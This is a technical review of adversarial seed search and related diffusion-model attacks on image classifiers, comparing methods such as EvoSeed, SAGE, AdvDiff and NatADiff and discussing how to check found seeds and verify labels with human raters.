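### Shifted and sorted seeds in Stable Diffusion

The most direct evidence on how unusual seeds affect pictures comes from *Synthetic Shifts to Initial Seed Vector Exposes the Brittle Nature* (Mao, Kotyan and colleagues, 2023), by the group that later made EvoSeed. The group altered the seeds of Stable Diffusion 2.1 in several ways and made 100 pictures for each of 100 ImageNet classes, using the prompt "a photo of a" followed by the class name. They then counted how often a strong classifier (88.55% accuracy on real ImageNet photographs) named the requested class. It did so for 71.6% of the pictures made from unaltered seeds.

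One alteration added the same constant to every coordinate of the seed. Another, which Mao and colleagues call a random shift, added random numbers between 0 and 1, multiplied by a scale factor. They note that accuracy fell twice as fast with the constant as with the random shift. This is almost certainly because numbers between 0 and 1 average one half, so a random shift with a scale of 0.3 raises the seed's mean by 0.15. When the two alterations change the mean by the same amount, the results are nearly identical.

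| Change in the seed's mean | Size in standard deviations of a seed's mean | Accuracy with a constant shift | Accuracy with a random shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 19.2 | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| −0.10 | 12.8 | 65.4% | 65.6% |
| −0.05 | 6.4 | 71.0% | 71.1% |
| 0.05 | 6.4 | 72.2% | 72.1% |
| 0.10 | 12.8 | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| 0.15 | 19.2 | 33.2% | 33.1% |

The change in the mean therefore did the damage, and the random differences between coordinates added almost nothing.

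Mao and colleagues describe these shifts as slight because, for a constant shift of 0.1, the shifted and unshifted distributions of a single coordinate overlap by 96%. The distributions of whole seeds, however, overlap by less than two parts in ten billion. The mean of a seed's 16,384 independent coordinates has a standard deviation of only 1/128, so a shift of 0.1 is 12.8 standard deviations, and about one unshifted seed in 10³⁷ would have a mean that high.

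Checking the seed's length would not detect a shift of 0.1 in every coordinate, because the shift lengthens the seed by only 0.9 standard deviations, well within the normal range.

A seed can also be very improbable without harming the picture. A shift of 0.05 in either direction, or 6.4 standard deviations, lowered accuracy by at most a point. Mao and colleagues also multiplied whole seeds by a constant. Accuracy fell to 62.9% when seeds were 10% longer (about 18 standard deviations), to 67.5% when they were 10% shorter, and to 7.8% when they were 20% longer. The worst case at ε = 0.3 in the earlier table lengthens a seed by only 4.4%, so Stable Diffusion would probably tolerate it.

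In the most revealing alteration, Mao and colleagues sorted the values in a square block in the upper left of the seed, changing only their order. Accuracy stayed at 71.4% with an 8 by 8 block, but fell to 56.3% at 16 by 16, 1.4% at 32 by 32, and 0.0% when they sorted the whole 64 by 64 array.

Sorting a seed's values doesn't change its mean, variance, length or Gaussian density N(z), because none of these depends on the order of the values. A seed can match all of these statistics and still never produce the requested object, so they can't show that a seed is ordinary.

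The damage also depends on the generator. Mao and colleagues randomly shifted the seeds of GLIDE, an older text-to-image model that works directly on pixels, by between −0.3 and 0.3, and its accuracy stayed about level across that range. They saw a large jump in its first sampling steps and suggest that this pulls a shifted seed back towards an ordinary one. When they sorted a block of the seed, the visible patch disappeared within a few steps.

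The sampler may be a simpler explanation for the difference. If GLIDE's sampler added fresh noise at every step, that noise would dilute any shift in the starting seed. Running both models with a deterministic sampler would show how much of the difference comes from the models themselves. Either way, we can't assume that a result about unusual seeds in one generator holds for another.

These 2023 experiments used publicly available models. I found no repeat of them on a generator released in 2025 or 2026, but Hwang and colleagues reported in 2025 that structured noise also spoils the images produced by FLUX, a newer text-to-image model.

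### EvoSeed and its random baseline

EvoSeed's random baseline, RandSeed, uses the random shift from the 2023 study. Kotyan and colleagues compared EvoSeed and RandSeed by FID (lower is better) in runs of 1,000 pictures. Each range below covers the four target classifiers.

| Pictures | FID with EDM-VP | FID with EDM-VE |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 32.2 | 31.2 |
| EvoSeed, ε = 0.1 | 35.2 to 42.6 | 34.8 to 42.5 |
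| EvoSeed, ε = 0.2 | 38.4 to 44.0 | 37.1 to 44.2 |
| EvoSeed, ε = 0.3 | 40.3 to 45.6 | 39.0 to 45.3 |
| RandSeed, ε = 0.1 | 124.0 to 126.9 | 109.9 to 112.5 |

RandSeed's pictures were far worse than EvoSeed's at the same bound. Kotyan and colleagues also compared each picture with the one from the unchanged seed, using a similarity score (SSIM) that equals 1 for identical images. EvoSeed's pictures scored 0.82 to 0.91 at ε = 0.1, and RandSeed's scored 0.24 to 0.28.

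This is hard to explain if RandSeed changed each coordinate independently. Its seeds would then be closer to the starting point than EvoSeed's, so its images should have changed less.

The pseudocode supports the earlier guess that RandSeed adds the same random number to every coordinate of a seed. It draws a number ηᵢ between −ε and ε and adds it to z, and the index i counts proposals in a population, not coordinates. In the simple Gaussian model above, if brightness follows the seed's mean, a shift of 0.1 would make the picture 5.5 standard deviations brighter than average, and it would look almost white.

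This reading also fits how the search progressed. RandSeed found most of its misread pictures in the first few generations and then hardly improved, as would be expected of a search that varies only one number and soon runs out of new pictures to try.

The range from −ε to ε fits less well, because it should darken pictures as often as it whitens them, unless F misreads the pale ones much more readily. The program may instead have reused the random shift of the 2023 study, which draws only positive numbers. Separate draws between 0 and 0.1 would always raise the mean, by 0.05 (2.8 standard deviations). Both versions are inferred from the published description and results, and only the code can show which one ran, if either did. A simple check would be to save a few of RandSeed's seeds, subtract the starting seeds, and see whether the differences vary between coordinates.

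A search bound of 0.1 admits badly distorted images if every coordinate moves together. EvoSeed searches the same box, so its better FID must come from which part of the box it searches. Its early proposals change coordinates independently, which barely moves their mean. But its objective doesn't stop later generations from drifting towards a common shift if that lowers F's confidence in the condition.

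### What EvoSeed's FID figures can show

An FID of 35 looks terrible beside the 1.79 that Karras and colleagues reported for the same type of generator. Most of the gap comes from the number of pictures. FID passes each picture through a network that summarizes it in 2,048 numbers, and then compares the means m and covariance matrices S of the two sets:

FID = |m₁ − m₂|² + trace(S₁ + S₂ − 2(S₁S₂)^½)

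A covariance matrix estimated from 1,000 images can capture variation in at most 999 of the 2,048 directions. The missing variation increases the computed distance even if the generator is perfect. Errors in the estimated mean increase it slightly more. Both effects shrink as the number of images grows.

EDM-VP's scores without any search show the size of this effect. Kotyan and colleagues reported 32.19 with 1,000 pictures in the earlier version of their paper and 4.18 in the later version, whose main experiment used 10,000. If the 4.18 came from 10,000 pictures and the excess shrinks in proportion to 1/N, the score for the usual 50,000 pictures should be about 1.7, close to the 1.79 that Karras and colleagues reported. EvoSeed's scores of 35 to 46 can therefore be interpreted only by comparison with the 31 or 32 for unsearched pictures.

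That comparison shows a modest change, which grows with the search bound. The change may be larger for the misread pictures alone, because the measured set probably included pictures that F still read correctly. At ε = 0.1, EvoSeed found a misread picture in 657 of 1,000 attempts on the standard classifier. By the 1/N rule, even 657 ordinary pictures should have an FID well above 40, but the reported FID is 35.16, so it was probably computed on all 1,000 final pictures.

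Part of the change may also be unrelated to unusual seeds. Images that F misclassifies are likely to be odd whether or not a search found them, so a set of only fresh draws that F misclassified would probably have a higher FID too. Kotyan and colleagues didn't measure this. Without that measurement, a rise in FID from 32 to 40 could mean that the search left the typical set or just that images that are hard to classify look different from easy ones.

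### Keeping optimized noise typical

Since 2025, several groups have optimized a generator's noise to raise some score, such as a model's estimate of how attractive a picture is, and found that the score can rise while the picture gets worse. Researchers call this reward hacking. A seed search has the same weakness, because it can make the classifier misread the image by ruining the volcano.

ReNO uses the older remedy of penalizing seeds of unusual length. *ORIGEN* (2025) points out that this does not directly stop the search from drifting far from the Gaussian distribution, and that the search may settle at a poor local optimum. The penalty treats all seeds of the right length as equally good, including one whose values are fully sorted. *InpaintSLat* (2026), on filling in missing parts of 3D objects, adds penalties on the mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis of the noise, after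 finding that the newly generated region became more distorted as optimization went on. These four statistics also ignore the order of the values.

Hwang and colleagues add a penalty to catch patterns in the order of the noise values. It uses the Fourier transform, which describes an array as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Ordinary noise has about the same power at every frequency, while a smooth or repeating pattern concentrates its power in a few. They tested the penalty on FLUX by starting from a checkerboard instead of noise and minimizing different penalties. Penalties on length or kurtosis left the checkerboard clearly visible after 10,000 steps, but theirs removed it and produced a clean picture.

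They also optimized FLUX's noise to raise an aesthetic score and checked the results with two preference models not used in the optimization. Without a penalty, the aesthetic score rose while the other two scores fell steadily. With their penalty, all three scores reached the highest values of any method they compared.

Hwang and colleagues warn, however, that a low value of their penalty does not guarantee that a seed is Gaussian. One reason may be that they randomly shuffle the seed's values before applying the penalty. Shuffling helps to break up patterns during optimization, but it also turns a sorted seed into an ordinary one before the penalty is calculated. If the penalty were used to test finished seeds, it would therefore be low even for the sorted seeds that reduced Stable Diffusion's accuracy to zero.

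*Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (2026) projects each gradient onto a set of arrays whose frequencies look like those of ordinary noise, so every update resembles noise. It uses no penalty.

Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *StressDream*, come closest to seed search. They optimize the initial noise of models that generate video of what a robot or car will see next, looking for plausible accidents that random sampling would miss. One of their models has a seed of 921,600 numbers. Their penalty is a weighted sum of three terms:

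λ₁ · (|z| − √n)² + λ₂ · (correlation between coordinates) + λ₃ · (variation in power between frequency bands)

They shuffle the seed for the correlation term but not for the frequency term, so the frequency term should detect a sorted seed.

Seo and colleagues ran one experiment in which the right answer is known. A simulated car drives at constant speed, and at each step its steering reverses with probability 0.2. For 5,000 combinations of starting state and steering commands, they calculated whether the car could enter a forbidden circle, then searched the model's noise for a seed that made it predict an entry. With the penalty, the search found most of the possible failures and raised few false alarms, but without it the search often produced failures that could not happen. This is good evidence that unrestricted noise optimization can produce impossible failures, although the model was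 small, with a seed of 1,024 numbers.

Typical noise doesn't guarantee a realistic picture. Seo and colleagues say that their notion of plausibility reflects only what the model has learned and may not hold in the physical world. When they steered a driving model trained without collisions towards a collision, it produced fewer convincing collisions than random sampling from a model trained on them. *MIRA* (2025) argues that penalties on noise are insufficient because two nearby seeds can give very different pictures. It proposes constraining the distribution of images directly.

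### What a sound check would include

One statistic is not enough to check a found seed. The table shows how four altered seeds, each with 16,384 coordinates, would score on three simple tests.

| Altered seed | Length | Mean | Power across frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 added to every coordinate | 0.9 standard deviations too long | 12.8 standard deviations too high | excess at zero frequency only |
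| All values sorted | normal | normal | far from even |
| Independent uniform changes of up to 0.3 | 2.7 standard deviations too long | normal | even |
| Independent changes of exactly 0.3 up or down | 8 standard deviations too long | normal | even |

Each test misses at least one of these seeds, but they are easy to run together on the values in their original order. A few thousand fresh draws would show the normal range of each statistic. The check should also flag seeds that are *too* regular. A strong penalty on length can push every seed's length to almost exactly √n, whereas the lengths of ordinary seeds scatter around it. If the search used a statistic as a penalty, the check needs others as well, because an optimizer can keep that statistic normal and still leave the seed unusual in some other way.

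The best control would be a set of images generated from randomly drawn seeds that F also misclassifies, with the same mix of conditions. For the standard CIFAR-10 classifier, collecting 1,000 of them would require generating about 24,000 images, fewer than nine full-length EvoSeed searches generate. One could then compare the seed statistics and FID of this set with those of an equal number of images found by search. One could also train a small network to distinguish the seeds behind the two sets. If it did clearly better than chance on new examples, the search would be finding a different kind of seed from the random ones that cause misclassification.

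Calculating log p(x) for a sample of both sets is also practical, because dG/dz is only a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix. This would show whether the search favours pictures from the thin, highly stretched bands between classes. Kotyan and colleagues report FID, SSIM and related measures of picture quality for EvoSeed, but no statistics on the seeds.

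## Whether the classifier or the generator made the mistake

When F's label differs from the condition, EvoSeed counts the disagreement as F's error, though the generator may have drawn the wrong thing. Someone who trusts the classifier can use the same kind of search to find seeds that make the generator fail. *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called SAGE. SAGE sometimes returns pictures that the generator drew correctly but the classifier misread, which are the pictures EvoSeed is meant to find. Liu and colleagues had people check the pictures, so their results show how often such a search finds the wrong kind of error.

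### How SAGE searches

SAGE can also search over prompts, but only its seed search matters here. The prompt is always "A photo of a" followed by one of 20 common objects, such as a cat or a laptop. Several image models judge whether the object is present, and D is the sum of their confidences in it. SAGE starts from an ordinary seed z and repeatedly updates a change η:

η ← η − r · 0.05 · sign(∂D/∂η)

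Here r is a random number between 0 and 1, and "sign" replaces each coordinate of the gradient with +1 or −1. The search takes up to 500 steps and keeps each coordinate of η between −1 and 1, a range more than three times as wide as EvoSeed's widest bound on CIFAR-10. (The paper's appendix defines D with the opposite sign. Anyone who puts that version into the published update would raise the judges' confidence instead of lowering it.)

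A gradient passed back through every sampling step can fade to almost nothing, so SAGE adds η in a second place, 20 steps before the end of sampling:

x*(20) = 0.9 · x(20) + 0.1 · η

The gradient for this second copy passes back through only the last 20 steps, so strictly speaking it describes a change to the partly denoised picture, not to the seed. It may still be useful because some of the starting noise survives to that stage. Once the search ends, SAGE drops the shortcut and makes the final picture from z + η alone. The shortcut hardly alters the picture. The top label differed in only 0.02% of 256,000 pairs of pictures made with and without it.

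Liu and colleagues attached the shortcut at six points, with 100 searches at each. When the shortcut was attached up to 30 steps from the end, every search succeeded according to the automatic judges. At 40 steps, success fell to 86%, which they attribute to the vanishing gradient. People confirmed between 69% and 78% of the failures, with no clear trend for samples of this size.

### Classifiers as judges

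SAGE searches for the generator's mistakes, so an image that only fools a classifier is a false positive. Liu and colleagues therefore combined a standard image classifier, an object detector and a classifier trained to withstand corruptions such as noise and blur. The search could still find images that fooled the combined models through unusual styles or faint adversarial patterns.

They then added a classifier trained on edge maps, which are ImageNet pictures reduced to their outlines. An edge map has no colour or fur texture, so a search can lower this classifier's confidence in "cat" only by changing the cat's outline. In a test of 40 searches on Stable Diffusion 2.1, people confirmed a generator failure in 13 (32.5%) without the edge-based classifier and 31 (77.5%) with it. Even with only 40 searches, a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

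The main experiment used 512 searches per setting and compared SAGE with plain gradient search, which computes gradients through the whole sampler. A search counts as a "success" in this table if the generator failed.

| Generator | Search | Success according to classifiers | Success according to people | Outlier seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | plain gradient | 64.3% | 12.5% | 75.0% |
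| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SAGE | 100% | 80.7% | 12.7% |
| DeepFloyd | plain gradient | 59.8% | 11.3% | 72.4% |
| DeepFloyd | SAGE | 100% | 74.6% | 14.1% |
| GLIDE | SAGE | 100% | 88.9% | 8.6% |

Three raters from a pool of seven students scored each picture from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the prompt. An average below 3 counted as a generator failure. The raters mostly agreed. For 76.2% of pictures, at least two gave the same score and the third was within one point. When the average is close to 3, though, a one-point change in a single rater's score can determine whether the picture counts as a generator failure.

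The plain gradient search was better for testing classifiers. If the failures that people confirmed are a subset of those the classifiers reported, the plain search on Stable Diffusion found a picture that fooled the classifiers, but not people, in 51.8% of runs, or four out of five of its apparent successes. With SAGE, such pictures made up only 19.3%. Both searches used the same generator, so the share of mistakes made by the classifier rather than the generator must depend heavily on the search and on how hard its classifiers are to fool.

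EvoSeed is more like the plain search because it searches against a single classifier and doesn't check shape. This similarity is some evidence that most of the images it finds are classifier errors, but the evidence is indirect because EvoSeed's main experiment used a different generator and a much tighter bound.

Some of the generator's failures were pictures distorted beyond recognition, and others looked natural but showed only a typical background, without the object. Liu and colleagues measured how often the second kind appears in new random samples, using five objects for which SAGE had found generation to be fragile, including umbrellas and basketballs. The rate was 2.7% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 9.2% for version 1.5 and 50.5% for GLIDE. Even at 2.7%, the isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of all seeds lie within a distance of 1.93 of a seed that produces a picture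 without its object.

### Whether SAGE's test for outliers suits a long seed

Liu and colleagues called a seed an outlier if it failed the Shapiro–Wilk test at the 5% level, or if its mean or variance went beyond 0.05 or 1.05. The Shapiro–Wilk test sorts the seed's n values and compares them with what a sorted Gaussian sample should look like:

W = (Σ aᵢ · x₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

where x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value, x̄ is the mean and the aᵢ are fixed weights. A value of W close to 1 means a good fit.

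W is computed after the values are sorted, so a fully sorted seed, the kind that ruined Stable Diffusion's pictures, has the same W as the original. Adding a constant to every value or multiplying them all by a constant also leaves W unchanged, which is why the limits on mean and variance are needed.

Those limits are loose for a seed of 16,384 numbers. They allow a variance 4.5 standard deviations above its expected value and a shift of 0.05 in the mean. No fresh draw would have a mean that far off, although the shift barely affected Stable Diffusion's accuracy.

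The length of the seed is also a problem, because R's built-in version of the test does not accept samples of more than 5,000 values, and SciPy's warns that its p-value may be inaccurate above that size. Even a perfectly calibrated test at the 5% level rejects about 5% of ordinary seeds, so the baseline for SAGE's 12.7% is 5%, not zero.

The test can also miss large moves. If every coordinate of a 16,384-number seed moved by 0.2, up or down at random, the seed would move a distance of 25.6, but the variance would rise to only 1.04 and the shape of the distribution would barely change. The test can therefore show that plain gradient search distorted its seeds more than SAGE did, but not that SAGE's seeds are typical.

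Liu and colleagues also argue that the distorted pictures come from connected regions of seeds, which therefore have a non-zero chance of being drawn. Any region with some volume has a non-zero chance, but that chance can be extremely small. For example, a box that contains 90% of draws in each of 16,384 coordinates contains only about one in 10⁷⁵⁰ complete seeds. Their report that distorted pictures also appear in random sampling is much better evidence.

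### The argument from low transfer

Kotyan and colleagues acknowledge that a black-box search makes it hard to tell whether EvoSeed exploits the classifier or the generator. They conclude that it is mainly the classifier, by the following argument:

1. If the search exploited the generator, the pictures requested as "cat" would mostly show some other class, such as dogs.
2. Other classifiers would recognize the dogs, so almost every picture would transfer.
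3. Most of the pictures do not transfer.
4. The search therefore mainly exploits the target classifier.

This works against one explanation, that most of the found pictures plainly show another class. It even gives a limit on how many could. Suppose a share g of them plainly shows another class, and each of the other classifiers rejects the condition for at least 95% of those. Then

lowest transfer rate ≥ 0.95 · g

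The lowest rate was 15.02% for images found against the standard classifier and 37.30% for those found against the L2-robust one. So g is at most about 16% for the first group and 39% for the second. Kotyan and colleagues are right that plain swaps of one class for another can't account for most of the images EvoSeed found.

But the first premise leaves out other ways a generator can fail, such as drawing an animal halfway between a cat and a dog. Suppose every picture found were like this, and each of the other classifiers called one in five of them "dog". Transfer would be 20%, close to the measured rates for the standard classifier, yet hardly any of the pictures would be clearly misread. EvoSeed stops at the first wrong label, which makes borderline pictures more likely. Such pictures would explain the frequent confusion of cats with dogs, but they are a poor explanation for the confusion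 of birds with trucks, because it's hard to imagine a picture halfway between the two.

Distorted pictures would also transfer imperfectly between classifiers. If a picture shows nothing recognizable, some classifiers may still label it "cat" while others give it various other labels.

High transfer is no more reliable as a sign that the generator made the mistake. The L∞-robust classifier misread 73.60% of the pictures found against the L2-robust one, while the standard classifier misread 37.30%. Both were given the same pictures, so the difference must come from the classifiers. In SAGE's test without the edge-based classifier, three models acting together misread two thirds of the images found, though people did not judge them to be generator failures.

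Classifiers can agree on a label for an image that doesn't show the labelled object. When Liu and colleagues directed SAGE towards a chosen label, it produced distorted images that people could not make sense of. Both a standard classifier and a corruption-robust one gave these images the chosen label with high confidence. For example, they classified a white texture with black spots as a Dalmatian.

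Kotyan and colleagues' examples also include clear generator mistakes, such as the people whose gender does not match the prompt. Larger text-to-image models produced these images, but the transfer experiment used only CIFAR-10 generators, so the argument doesn't cover them. Nobody has reported how common such mistakes are among the images EvoSeed finds.

The transfer experiment could be more informative if it recorded which label each classifier gave. The published rates count any label other than the condition as a misclassification, so they don't distinguish a cat that one classifier labels "dog" and another labels "truck" from a cat that both label "dog". Sorting the images by the other classifiers' labels would separate these cases.

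| Answers of the other classifiers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| all give the condition | the target classifier misread the picture |
| all give the same wrong label | the generator drew that thing, or the classifiers share a weakness |
| different labels | the picture is ambiguous, distorted or simply hard |

This uses only predictions the experiment has already computed, so it needs no new pictures. People would then mainly need to look at the second and third groups, plus a small sample of the first as a check.

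### What SCOOTER asked people

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed procedure for testing unrestricted adversarial examples on people. Its definition of these examples is narrower than the one used so far because it starts from a real image that F classifies correctly. The altered image must keep the label that most people would give the original, while F must give it a different one. It must also look about as real to people as an unaltered image. This definition excludes images that a generator makes from scratch, as in seed search.

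Fazlija and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Participants first took a colour-blindness test and had to pick out the altered image in at least five of six pairs. Each person then rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), with six extra images to catch inattentive raters. The final data cover 346 people, six attacks and 34,600 ratings. Three of the attacks change colours and three use diffusion models. The researchers collected 50 complete sets of ratings for each diffusion attack.

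Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test to check whether two sets of images look equally real. The test starts by assuming that the average ratings differ by more than 0.2, and an attack passes only if the data contradict that assumption. An ordinary significance test can't show that the sets look equally real, because a small study may miss a difference between them.

None of the six attacks passed. These are the results for the three diffusion attacks, all aimed at a ResNet-50 classifier trained to resist small pixel changes.

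| Attack | Attack success rate | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

There is little doubt that people can see a difference. Failing an equivalence test does not prove this by itself, but the gaps are five to twelve times the permitted 0.2. A less robust target classifier might have needed smaller changes, which people might have noticed less.

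These ratings don't directly measure whether the label is right. A mushroom with strange edges can look obviously edited but still be a mushroom, while a picture can look natural but show a frog when the label is "mushroom". Fazlija and colleagues include the unchanged label in their definition, but their main experiment did not ask people what each altered image showed. This gap matters for ACA because its outputs are new images that only vaguely resemble the originals and often show the main object abstractly.

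Automatic substitutes for the raters did poorly on the harder cases. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, rated 95.8% of the real photographs positively. It rated 88.7% of DiffAttack's images negatively, but only 61.4% of ACA's and 29.5% of AdvPP's. Running it on every image would cost about $5 at most, compared with about £215 for one human study, so it might be useful for a first look.

A measure related to FID did even worse, giving its best score to NCF, a recolouring attack whose images people rated as the most obviously modified. Fazlija and colleagues take this as evidence against relying on such measures. Sample size may partly explain the result, since FID-like distances come out too high for small sets. NCF succeeded on about 2,735 photographs, while AdvPP, which got the worst score, succeeded on only about 241.

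The study's checks on raters and its mix of altered and unaltered images would work for seed search without changes, but raters would have to answer "what does this show?" instead of "does this look modified?"

### Correcting a success rate for wrong labels

Once people have labelled a random sample of the found pictures, the correction is simple:

corrected success rate = counted success rate × share of found pictures that people confirm

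The numbers in this example are invented. A search makes 1,000 attempts and records 970 successes, or 97%. Three people label each of 200 randomly chosen successes without seeing the condition or F's answer, and the majority label counts.

| What people see | Pictures | Who made the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| the requested object | 150 | the classifier |
| the object that F named | 24 | the generator |
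| some other object | 10 | both |
| no majority | 16 | unclear |

People confirm that the requested object appears in 75% of the sampled pictures, so the corrected success rate is 0.97 × 0.75, or about 73%. With 200 pictures, the 75% has a margin of error of six points, which puts the corrected rate between 67% and 79%.

The 10 pictures of some other object are also adversarial, and including them would raise the rate to about 78%. They are best reported separately, as are the 16 unclear pictures.

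Raters also make mistakes, especially with pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. To measure this, the study can mix in real photographs, reduced to the same size, whose labels are known. Suppose raters confirm a given label for 95% of the photographs that do show that class and for 2% of those that don't. If q is the true share of found pictures that show the requested object, then

0.75 = 0.95 · q + 0.02 · (1 − q)

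This gives q = 78.5% and a corrected success rate of about 76%. The estimate requires 600 ratings of found pictures plus the ratings of the photographs, a small fraction of the number in SCOOTER.

The error rate on fresh draws needs the same correction before anyone compares it with a search's. If F disagrees with the condition on 4.2% of fresh draws, but people confirm the requested object in only 60% of those disagreements, the real error rate is 2.5%. Finding one true misreading would then take about 40 fresh draws on average, instead of 24.

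## How seed search differs from other attacks that use a diffusion model

Seed search changes only the noise that a diffusion model starts from. Other attacks change the condition, the sampling steps, a compressed photograph or the generator itself. What an attack changes determines what access the attacker needs and how the picture can go wrong.

| What the attack changes | What stays fixed | What the attacker needs from the classifier |
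|---|---|---|
| the seed | condition, sampler, generator | confidences (gradients optional) |
| the numerical code for the condition | seed, sampler, generator | gradients |
| every denoising step | condition, generator, sometimes the seed | gradients |
| several partly denoised versions of a photograph | generator | gradients |
| one latent array made from a photograph | generator or decoder | gradients |
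| the generator's training data | seeds, sampler | examples that it misreads |

An attacker who can't get the target's gradients can use a substitute classifier and hope that the pictures transfer. (The decision-only method of Wang and Cullina needs no gradients, but it too starts from a photograph.)

### Changing the condition's embedding

SD-NAE, a 2023 method by Lin and colleagues, adjusts the embedding of the class word, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the generator. The seed is still an ordinary Gaussian draw, but the adjusted embedding no longer belongs to any real word. The generator will probably still draw a cat if the embedding stays close to that of "cat", but further away it may draw something else or nothing recognizable. The original word is therefore a less reliable substitute for a human judgement of the true label than in seed search, where the generator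 always receives the instruction "cat".

In the one direct comparison, EvoSeed clearly beat SD-NAE only when EvoSeed used its wider search bounds. Images made by changing embeddings may also transfer poorly to other classifiers. Chen, Chen and colleagues tested such changes in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* and found that the resulting images rarely fooled other classifiers. But the team was editing photographs, so the result may not hold for SD-NAE.

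### Guiding each denoising step

Guided sampling pushes the picture towards a wrong label b at every step. In AdvDiff, Dai and colleagues let the sampler take its normal step from x(t) to x(t−1) and then adjust the result:

x*(t−1) = x(t−1) + k · v(t) · ∇ log F_b(x(t−1))

Here F_b is F's confidence in b, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the values in the array. The factor v(t) is the variance of the fresh noise that the sampler adds at that step, and k sets the strength of the push. A deterministic sampler adds no fresh noise, which would make the push zero, so a guided attack can change the predicted noise instead:

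n̂* = n̂ − k · √(1 − a(t)) · ∇ log F_b

Guidance is fast because the gradient doesn't have to pass back through the whole sampler. AdvDiff took 9.2 seconds per ImageNet picture and fooled ResNet-50 in 99.8% of attempts.

Seed search leaves the generator G unchanged and looks for a better input, while guidance replaces G with a different function that depends on F. With 50 steps and arrays of 16,384 numbers, a seed search chooses 16,384 numbers, while guidance adds a push of that size at every step, or 819,200 numbers in total. Guidance can therefore reach pictures that the unguided generator would almost never make. Late pushes are the most likely to leave something unnatural in the picture, because few denoising steps remain to remove it.

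AdvDiff applies much of its guidance in the late steps. Dai and colleagues found guidance ineffective in the early steps because an ordinary classifier can't classify very noisy pictures. They suggest training a separate classifier on noisy pictures, which would need more access or more work.

AdvDiff also changes the seed. After finishing a picture, it calculates the gradient of log F_b for that picture, adds a multiple of it to the seed, and runs the guided sampler again. This avoids the long backward pass, but a change that would alter the finished picture's label may not do so when applied to its seed. Dai and colleagues used five rounds on ImageNet. They note that more rounds raise the success rate but disturb the distribution of the starting noise and lower image quality. AdvDiff can therefore have both problems, an unusual seed and an altered sampler.

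*ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) uses nearly the same push and adds an optional reference photograph. A saliency map marks the parts of the photograph that matter most for F to recognize the right label. At each step, the program blends a noisy copy of those parts into the picture being generated. This should help preserve the labelled object, because much of it comes from a real photograph, but it also ties the result to that photograph and could leave visible joins.

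Their paper describes two seed updates. The formula in the text adds fresh noise and a gradient term to the finished picture. At the noisiest step almost nothing of the picture would survive, so the new seed would be close to a fresh random draw. The published algorithm instead keeps the old seed and adds the gradient, so changes build up over its three rounds. The questions about unusual seeds that apply to EvoSeed also apply to the algorithm, but mostly not to the formula.

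With ResNet-50 as the substitute, ScoreAdv's images fooled nine other classifiers 51.2% of the time on average, against 49.7% for AdvDiff. The gap was about seven points when the substitute was VGG19 or ViT-B. Huang and Tang's comparison of image quality leaves out AdvDiff, so it doesn't show whether ScoreAdv's higher transfer rate came with lower image quality.

### NatADiff's objection to plain guidance

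Collins and colleagues argue that plain classifier guidance often produces what is in effect a norm-bounded adversarial example. In their example, the images made with and without guidance look almost the same and differ by a faint pixel pattern.

They offer this as a hypothesis, with the following reasoning. Small pixel changes can fool an ordinary classifier, so misread images lie very close to almost every realistic image. The diffusion model pulls the picture towards realistic images, while the classifier's gradient pulls it towards label b. The easiest way to satisfy both pulls is to make a realistic picture of c and add a tiny pattern that F classifies as b, because drawing features of b would require a much larger change.

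Results for AdvDiff give some support to the idea of a faint pattern. Dai and colleagues report an SSIM of 0.96 (1 means identical) for its pictures, presumably compared with pictures made without guidance. However, the similarity scores may not be reliable, because the same table gives 0.21 for a pixel attack that they say they limited to 8/255, which is implausibly low for such a small change. They also describe AdvDiff's pictures as combining features of the target label, which conflicts with the idea of a faint pattern.

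NatADiff (Collins et al.) tries to make those features visible. First, it gives F the estimated clean picture x̂ instead of the noisy array, so that F has an input it can classify. Then it averages F's outputs over several transformed copies of x̂. A faint pattern that fools F in one position often fails after a shift or a crop, so averaging weakens the part of the gradient that would create it.

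In early experiments this wasn't enough. Collins and colleagues suggest that, if the starting noise is too far from any natural error, the remaining gradient pushes the picture off the image manifold. They therefore also guide the generator towards a mixture of both classes:

n̂* = n̂(∅) + (1 − μ) · ω · [n̂(c) − n̂(∅)] + μ · ρ · [n̂(c and b) − n̂(∅)] − k · √(1 − a(t)) · g

The first bracket is ordinary guidance towards c. The second uses a prompt that names both classes, such as "banana and burger". The weights ω and ρ set the strengths, and g is the averaged classifier gradient scaled to length 1. μ, set to 0.2, controls how much the two-class prompt counts. With μ = 0, only the guidance towards c and the classifier gradient remain.

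NatADiff also adds noise back at some steps and denoises again, which can repair damage to the image. Generating one image took about 103 seconds on an RTX 4090 graphics card.

A seed search would move a badly placed starting seed. The isoperimetric inequality implies that it would rarely have to move the seed far, although the nearest seed whose image the classifier misreads might produce a picture of the wrong object.

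Collins and colleagues tested both kinds of guidance with Stable Diffusion 1.5, making 2,000 pictures per run. They chose the wrong label either at random or as the class whose name was closest in meaning to the true one. Transfer in the table is the average over the eight classifiers not used for guidance. The FID here measures distance from ImageNet-A, a collection of real photographs that classifiers misread.

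| Classifier used for guidance, choice of wrong label | Transfer, plain | Transfer, NatADiff | FID to misread photographs, plain | FID to misread photographs, NatADiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, random | 31.4% | 51.8% | 92.4 | 77.3 |
| ResNet-50, similar | 38.9% | 64.3% | 92.7 | 95.9 |
| Inception-v3, random | 34.5% | 49.8% | 89.2 | 78.2 |
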